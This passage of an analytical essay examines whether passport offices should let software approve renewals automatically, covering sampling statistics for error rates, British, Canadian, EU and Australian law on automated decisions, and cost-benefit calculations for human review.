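Suppose an office thoroughly investigates *n* randomly chosen automatic approvals and finds nothing wrong. If the true share of wrongful approvals is *p*, the probability of a completely clean sample is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The office can be 95% confident that *p* is below the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

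The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 3,000 clean checks, the office could claim that fewer than one approval in 1,000 was wrong. To claim fewer than one in 10,000, it would need 30,000 clean checks. One wrongful approval among those 30,000 would weaken the claim to about one in 6,300.

The calculation assumes that the second check would catch any mistake. If it catches only a share *s* of them, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (*n* × *s*). For 30,000 checks that find no errors, this gives:

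| Share of wrongful approvals the check would catch | What the office could claim |
|---|---|
| 100% | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |
| 86% | Fewer than 1 in 8,600 |
| 50% | Fewer than 1 in 5,000 |
| 10% | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
| 0% | Nothing |

The 86% row corresponds to the Sydney passport officers' miss rate of 14%. Re-examination by photo alone would probably catch fewer than 86% of the impostors in the sample, because they would already have fooled the software. Running the same software again would catch hardly any. The investigators would need new evidence, such as an interview or a supervised photo.

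If each investigation took an hour, 30,000 of them would occupy about 18 examiners for a year, a small commitment for an office that had about 4,700 staff in 2022. The burden on applicants would be harder to justify, since nearly all of them would be honest. Some would fail to attend, and the office couldn't leave them out of the results, because an impostor would be especially likely to stay away. If 300 of the 30,000 never appeared and the office knew nothing else about them, the true rate of impostors could be as high as one in 100.

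Sampling is also limited in what it can prove. If an office automatically approves two million renewals a year, a wrongful approval rate just under one in 10,000 still allows nearly 200 wrongful passports. To claim a rate below one in a million, the office would need to check three million renewals without finding a wrongful approval, more than all the renewals it had approved automatically.

The rate of wrongful approvals might be low only because few impostors applied. To measure how well the software stops impostors, an office would have to submit test applications with photos of lookalikes. The results would be more useful than the overall rate to an office deciding whether it could safely tell the public about automatic approval, since the news might attract more impostors. The overall rate matters more to an applicant worried about identity theft.

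Random selection could also show what difference examiners make. An office could send a random half of the renewals that qualify for automatic approval to examiners and let the software approve the rest. The two groups would then be equally difficult on average, unlike ordinary referrals and automatic approvals. The office would soon see differences in time and cost, but differences in wrongful approvals would take far longer to detect. With 30,000 renewals in each group, error rates of one and two in 10,000 would produce about three and six wrongful approvals, a gap that could easily be due to chance. With 300,000 in each group, the expected numbers would be 30 and 60, and the office could tell the two rates apart if it investigated every approval.

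Australia's immigration department reviews a sample of its visa cases. A passport office could do the same with its approvals and publish how many cases it sampled, how it chose them, what the investigators checked and how many errors they found.

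## The case for and against removing human review

A passport office needs the legal power to approve applications automatically before it weighs the merits of doing so. British data protection law changed this year and now deals in some detail with decisions that nobody reviews.

### The British rules

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* changed the rules on automated decisions in the UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law. The new rules have been fully in force since 5 February 2026, and the UK government describes them as a "more permissive framework" in its summary of the Act. Before the change, people had a general right, with a few exceptions, not to have a computer alone make a significant decision about them. Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected in written evidence to Parliament that the change would remove this right for every decision that doesn't use "special category"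 data, the kinds of information the law protects most.

The rules cover a decision if it is significant and no person had a meaningful part in it. A decision is significant if it has a legal effect on somebody, or an effect of similar weight, whether good or bad. The same Act's separate rules for the police cover only adverse effects, so Parliament could have left favourable decisions out of these rules too.

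An automatic passport approval probably counts as an automated decision with a legal effect. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, consulted on draft guidance about automated decision-making (ADM) until 29 May (ICO, 2026). One chapter, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), lists approving or refusing a visa or permit among decisions with a legal effect. It doesn't mention passports, and the Home Office could argue that a renewal only confirms a nationality the applicant already has. The department could also argue that its software makes no decision, since the ICO excludes systems that merely apply a rule somebody set beforehand, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. That exclusion seems to cover checking that a name hasn't changed, but not comparing two faces, because the outcome then depends on how the software evaluates the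 photos.

The law is stricter about face matching. Biometric data used to identify a person is special category data, and software may not make a significant decision with it alone unless one of these conditions holds:

- the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data behind the decision;
- the decision is necessary for a contract, and there is a substantial public interest in using the data;
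- the law requires or authorises the decision, and there is a substantial public interest in using the data.

Consent is a weak basis for a passport office, because people must give it freely and an applicant who needs a passport can't get one elsewhere. An office could solve this by offering human review to anyone who declined. Legal authority is a more likely basis. HM Passport Office issues passports under the royal prerogative, the powers the Crown holds without an Act of Parliament, and it cites substantial public interest as its reason for processing passport photos. According to the ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026), a common law power can be enough even if no statute mentions automation. But automation must be the most reasonable and proportionate way to achieve the purpose, and the organisation should document why. An office would find it hard to show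 that automation meets this test if it had never compared its software with its examiners.

If the decision is lawful, the office must still tell people about it, let them comment on it and contest it, and give them access to a human who can intervene. These safeguards suit refusals much better than approvals, because hardly any applicant will contest an approval.

HM Passport Office's promise to applicants also focuses on refusals. Its *Privacy information notice (accessible version)* (2024), which dates from 18 months before the new rules took effect, says that "complex or adverse decisions will always be taken by a trained officer or caseworker". The promise helps an honest applicant whose photo fails to match, but it still allows the office to approve anyone by software.

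### Canada, the European Union and Australia

Canadian departments follow the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which sorts systems into four levels by their likely impact. The level largely determines how much scrutiny a system gets. The version that applied until June 2025 let software decide alone at the two lower levels but required a person to make the final decision at the two higher ones. The assessors found that the passport renewal tool has "little to no impact", which matches the description of the lowest level. At that level, the directive required neither a peer review nor a notice to the public.

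The directive covers full automation, but it also applies when a system makes an intermediate finding and an officer decides, or when face recognition picks out people for additional scrutiny, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A referral after a failed photo comparison seems to fit that description. Departments must also monitor their systems' results and publish information on how effective the systems are, which could one day give Canadians the error rates missing from the passport programme's notices. Amendments in June 2025 strengthened testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

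The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes extra duties, including human oversight, on systems it classes as high-risk. These include remote biometric identification, but the Act exempts software whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. The one-to-one comparison at renewal fits this exemption well. Searching the whole database for the same face goes beyond confirming a claim, although lawyers could dispute whether the search is "remote" when the applicant supplied the photo. Even where the exemption applies, software may not be allowed to grant the passport, because EU data protection law still contains the general restriction on automated decisions that Britain has replaced.

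A 2018 bill would have let Australia's foreign minister use computer programs to make decisions under the passport law, which could have included issuing passports. The amendment Parliament passed in 2023 appears to be narrower. It allows programs to disclose personal information through the government's identity-matching services, so officials would need some other legal authority before software could approve a renewal on its own.

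### Consistency, speed and skill

The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) lists consistency as one of the main benefits of automated decisions, and it is an advantage for passports. Software gives the same score each time it compares the same two photos at the same settings, while the passport officers tested in Sydney varied widely in accuracy.

The ICO also warns that automated errors can spread quickly. If one examiner in a hundred misunderstands a rule, about 1% of applications are at risk, but if a software update sets the matching threshold too low, every renewal gets the weaker check. At two million renewals a year, a fault lasting one week would affect about 38,000. However, an office that discovered the fault could run the corrected software on all 38,000 pairs of photos and pick out those that no longer matched, while somebody would have to reread the files to correct an examiner's mistakes.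 I would count this easier correction in favour of software only if the office had recorded which version and threshold approved each renewal.

Automation speeds up renewals that pass every check. Its effect on other renewals depends on what the office does with the examiners' time it frees. If a million people renew, and an examiner needs three minutes for each of 900,000 simple cases and 20 minutes for each of 100,000 harder ones, handing the simple cases to software frees 45,000 hours.

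| | Hours of examiners' work | Extra work if 20,000 simple cases become hard |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners review everything | 78,300 | 7% |
| Software approves the simple cases | 33,300 | 20% |

If the office keeps its staff, it has 45,000 spare hours and the referred applicants should get their passports sooner. If it cuts staff to match the lower workload, those applicants gain nothing, and a slightly stricter threshold or a worse photo checker could then create a backlog made up entirely of people the software had failed to approve.

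Examiners who see only referrals may also lose their sense of what an ordinary application looks like, and recruits would have fewer easy cases to learn from. This worry is probably exaggerated for face comparison, since longer-serving officers in Sydney were no more accurate. Seeing only referrals may even help examiners catch impostors, because people tend to miss fewer mismatches when mismatches are more common. If 100 of a million applicants were impostors, and the software referred 98 of them along with 5,000 honest people, about one referral in 52 would be an impostor, compared with one application in 10,000 if examiners saw everything. The loss of skill matters more for checking documents and unusual histories, and when the software breaks down. An office could guard against this loss by continuing to give every examiner some ordinary renewals.

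### Rules that a fraudster can learn

Fixed rules treat applicants alike, and managers can read and correct the rules. But a fraudster can also learn them, and would find an examiner's judgement harder to predict. Even if the office keeps its threshold secret, somebody who submits several applications with slightly different photos may be able to tell from the processing times which ones went to an examiner.

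It would be wrong to conclude that human review is secret or incorruptible. HM Passport Office publishes much of its guidance to examiners, and an examiner can be bribed. An office can also make software less predictable by sending some passing applications to examiners at random. If it referred 5% of them, and examiners caught half the frauds they saw, each fraudulent application would have a 2.5% chance of discovery. A gang submitting 20 would have about a 40% chance of losing at least one:

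1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.40

If random referral exposes one of a gang's 20 fraudulent applications, investigators could trace the other 19, particularly if the gang reused a phone number or delivery address. Random referral does much less to deter a man who wants only his brother's passport, because he needs to succeed only once.

### Review in name only

Many people want a human to answer for each decision. If an examiner approves an impostor, investigators can ask what the examiner saw and why it seemed acceptable. If the software approves one automatically, responsibility lies with the people who chose the software, set the threshold and decided that a match was enough. A passport office can name those officials, but it may be less comfortable doing so than naming an examiner.

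Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that a human reviewer can make accountability worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. Having a reviewer then makes faulty software look legitimate, and the reviewer gets blamed for its mistakes. Green wants agencies to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the proposed oversight works before they rely on either.

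An Australian example illustrates his point, although it concerned the release of data and involved no algorithm. In 2018 the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade described how its staff handled other agencies' requests to match faces against passport photos. According to Biometric Update's *Australian Foreign Affairs seeks automated process for applying facial biometrics*, staff in practice never rejected a request that gave a reason, attached a face, came from an official email address and included a statement that the sender took responsibility. The department admitted these decisions were "in a sense, mechanistic". It estimated it received a few hundred requests a year but had no log to count them from.

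Replacing that kind of review with software would lose very little and might at least produce a log. But the department overstated the benefits when it argued that automation would eliminate any potential for bias. NIST's tests have since shown that false match rates differ widely between groups.

Organisations may not realise how little their reviewers do. For a report on recruitment, the ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and found that many were probably relying on decisions made solely by software, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. British law tries to cover such cases by treating a decision as automated unless a person is meaningfully involved. Under the ICO's draft, that person must be trained, have the relevant information and the authority to change the result, and act before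 the decision takes effect. For the intelligence services, the Act requires only that a person have an opportunity to influence the decision.

An examiner who clicks through hundreds of matches a day would probably not meet the ICO's test. But Green's argument doesn't show that the office should remove that examiner, because an office that dropped a useless human check without testing its software would still be relying on an untested safeguard.

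### Who an approve-only system can harm

A system that can approve passports but not refuse them can still issue one wrongly, even though the worst it can do to an applicant is send the case to a person. According to the Government of Canada's summary, its assessors found that face recognition has little to no effect on people's rights because it doesn't make the decision to issue or refuse a passport. But a match lets a routine renewal continue towards automatic approval, so a false match can lead the approval system to issue a passport wrongly. Assessing the two systems separately could miss this risk.

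Referrals also harm honest people unequally if the software refers one group more often than another. Suppose an office receives 100,000 renewals from honest people in each of two groups, and its software refers 2% of the first group and 6% of the second. If a referral adds ten days, 2,000 people in the first group and 6,000 in the second wait longer. If examiners then wrongly refuse 1% of those referred, they refuse 20 people in the first group and 60 in the second. The software's higher referral rate triples the second group's risk of wrongful refusal, even though examiners make every refusal.

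An office could detect some of this by recording how often examiners clear referrals from each group. If examiners clear nearly everyone in one group but find real problems in another, the software is probably referring too many people from the first group. The BBC's test of the British photo checker is a reason to include photo warnings in that count.

A victim of identity theft arguably has the same legal right as an applicant to contest an approval, since the office used their name and record to reach it, but they can't use that right if they don't know that someone has applied in their name. Human review protects them only if the examiner notices the impostor.

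A warning might protect passport holders better. HM Passport Office already tries to send people a text, email or letter when their passport is close to expiring. It could also use the contact details it held before the application arrived to tell the holder that somebody had applied to renew their passport. Some people would have moved or changed their number, and a brother living in the same house could intercept a letter. But the message would cost very little, and it would let the office ask the one person who certainly knows whether the application is genuine.

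### Police searches of passport photos

Some objections to automated passport checks are about what else the government does with the photos. Wilding and Hymas reported in *Police secretly conducting facial recognition searches of passport database* that police forces have had the British passport database searched for suspects' faces. Privacy International's *Revealed* reports 2 searches in 2020, 417 in 2023 and 377 between January and October 2024. The campaign group says the database holds over 58 million searchable photos, and that the searches had no clear legal basis and took place without Parliament's knowledge.

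The Home Office has since published guidance for its staff, *Facial image search requests* (2025). Before a search, staff must be satisfied that it has a legal basis and is necessary and proportionate. In a later update, the Home Office asked police forces to check their own databases first and said that a match is not an expert opinion, a sensible warning for a search of 58 million photos.

People who gave a photo to get a passport have good reason to object to its use in police searches. But keeping examiners on renewals wouldn't prevent such searches, because the office would hold the photos anyway. Parliament could restrict police access whether or not software approved passports. The objection is a stronger argument for limits on reuse, and perhaps for caution about building larger face databases, than for human review.

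### When a review is worth its cost

Human review of an application that the software has passed is worth paying for if the harm it prevents exceeds its cost. Let *f* be the share of these applications that are fraudulent, *d* the share of those frauds that an examiner catches, *c* the cost of a review and *L* the average loss from a fraud. The review pays for itself if

*f* × *d* × *L* > *c*, or *L* > *c* ÷ (*f* × *d*)

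Suppose that in a hypothetical office, one application in 100,000 is fraudulent, examiners catch half of the frauds and each review costs £3. Reviewing a million applications would cost £3 million and catch five of the ten frauds, or £600,000 per fraud caught. Reviewing every application would be worth the cost only if a wrongly issued passport did more than £600,000 of damage on average.

None of these numbers comes from a real office, and the answer depends heavily on two that nobody has measured, *f* and *d*. This is how the break-even loss changes with them:

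| Fraud among applications the software passes | Examiner catches half | Examiner catches a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | £600,000 | £3,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | £60,000 | £300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | £6,000 | £30,000 |
| 1 in 100 | £600 | £3,000 |

Examiners may catch fewer than the assumed half of these impostors, who have already fooled the software. At £30 an hour, a £3 review lasts only six minutes. The calculation also leaves out the cost of delaying honest applicants. If examiners wrongly questioned 1% of applicants and each delay cost the applicant £20, the average cost of a review would rise to £3.20 and the break-even loss to £640,000.

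Deterrence strengthens the case for keeping human review. The fraud rate I used is right only if impostors behave the same whether or not anybody reviews renewals. Suppose news of automatic approval raised the number of frauds passing the software from 10 per million to 30. All 30 would succeed without review. If review were kept, the number would stay at 10 and only five would succeed. Review would then prevent 25 wrongful passports for the same £3 million, or £120,000 each. I don't know of any evidence on how strongly impostors respond to the removal of review, and this assumption changes the result more than the cost of the delays does.

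The cost of a wrongful passport is also hard to estimate. Most may do modest damage, but one used by a trafficker or a terrorist could easily cost more than £600,000. The formula uses the average cost, so the worst cases justify universal review only if they are common enough to raise that average above £600,000. Some people would pay the £3 for review regardless, since it is about 3% of the British online fee, but they should know that in this example it prevents five wrongful passports in a million.

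### Choosing which renewals to review

An office doesn't have to treat all renewals alike. In the same example, suppose the riskiest 5% of applications contain half of the frauds. These applications might have a match score just above the threshold, rely on a very old photo on file or be for the replacement of a passport reported lost. One in 10,000 of these 50,000 applications is fraudulent, compared with one in 190,000 of the other 950,000.

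| Applications reviewed, per million | Cost | Frauds caught, of 10 | Cost per fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | £3,000,000 | 5 | £600,000 |
| A random 5% | £150,000 | 0.25 | £600,000 |
| The riskiest 5% | £150,000 | 2.5 | £60,000 |
| The other 95% | £2,850,000 | 2.5 | £1,140,000 |

Reviewing only the riskiest 5% of applications finds half as many frauds as reviewing all of them, at a twentieth of the cost. For an office that already does this, the relevant figure is in the last row of the table, which shows that reviewing the other 95% costs £1.14 million for each additional fraud found.

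These savings depend on the office knowing which applications are risky. HM Passport Office uses application data to identify patterns of fraud and develop risk indicators, but it can learn only from detected frauds. If it then reviews only applications that resemble those frauds, it will find more of the same kind and may become more confident in indicators that miss other kinds. The indicators can also be unfair. The ICO warns against judging individuals by broad categories, and an indicator based on birthplace could send one ethnic group to examiners far more often than others. Details of the application itself, such as a weak match or a new delivery address, seem safer, although match scores can also differ between groups.

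Reviewing a random 5% catches very few frauds compared with reviewing the riskiest 5%, and it costs as much per fraud as universal review. It is useful because it finds frauds outside the risky group, from which the office can learn what its indicators miss. A six-minute review is too weak for that purpose. Thorough one-hour investigations of 30,000 random approvals would cost about £900,000 at the same hourly rate, and would give the office an estimate of its own error rate, which it currently lacks. Adding a review of the riskiest 5% would bring the total to £1.05 million, about a third of the cost of universal review.

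Under the ICO's draft guidance, renewals that nobody checks are still automated decisions, even if HM Passport Office checks others at random. The office would therefore still need its safeguards and its legal basis for using biometric data. It would also have to start its investigations quickly, because 28 days after issuing a passport it normally deletes the personal information it obtained from other organisations to verify the application. An investigator who started later would have to ask for that information again.
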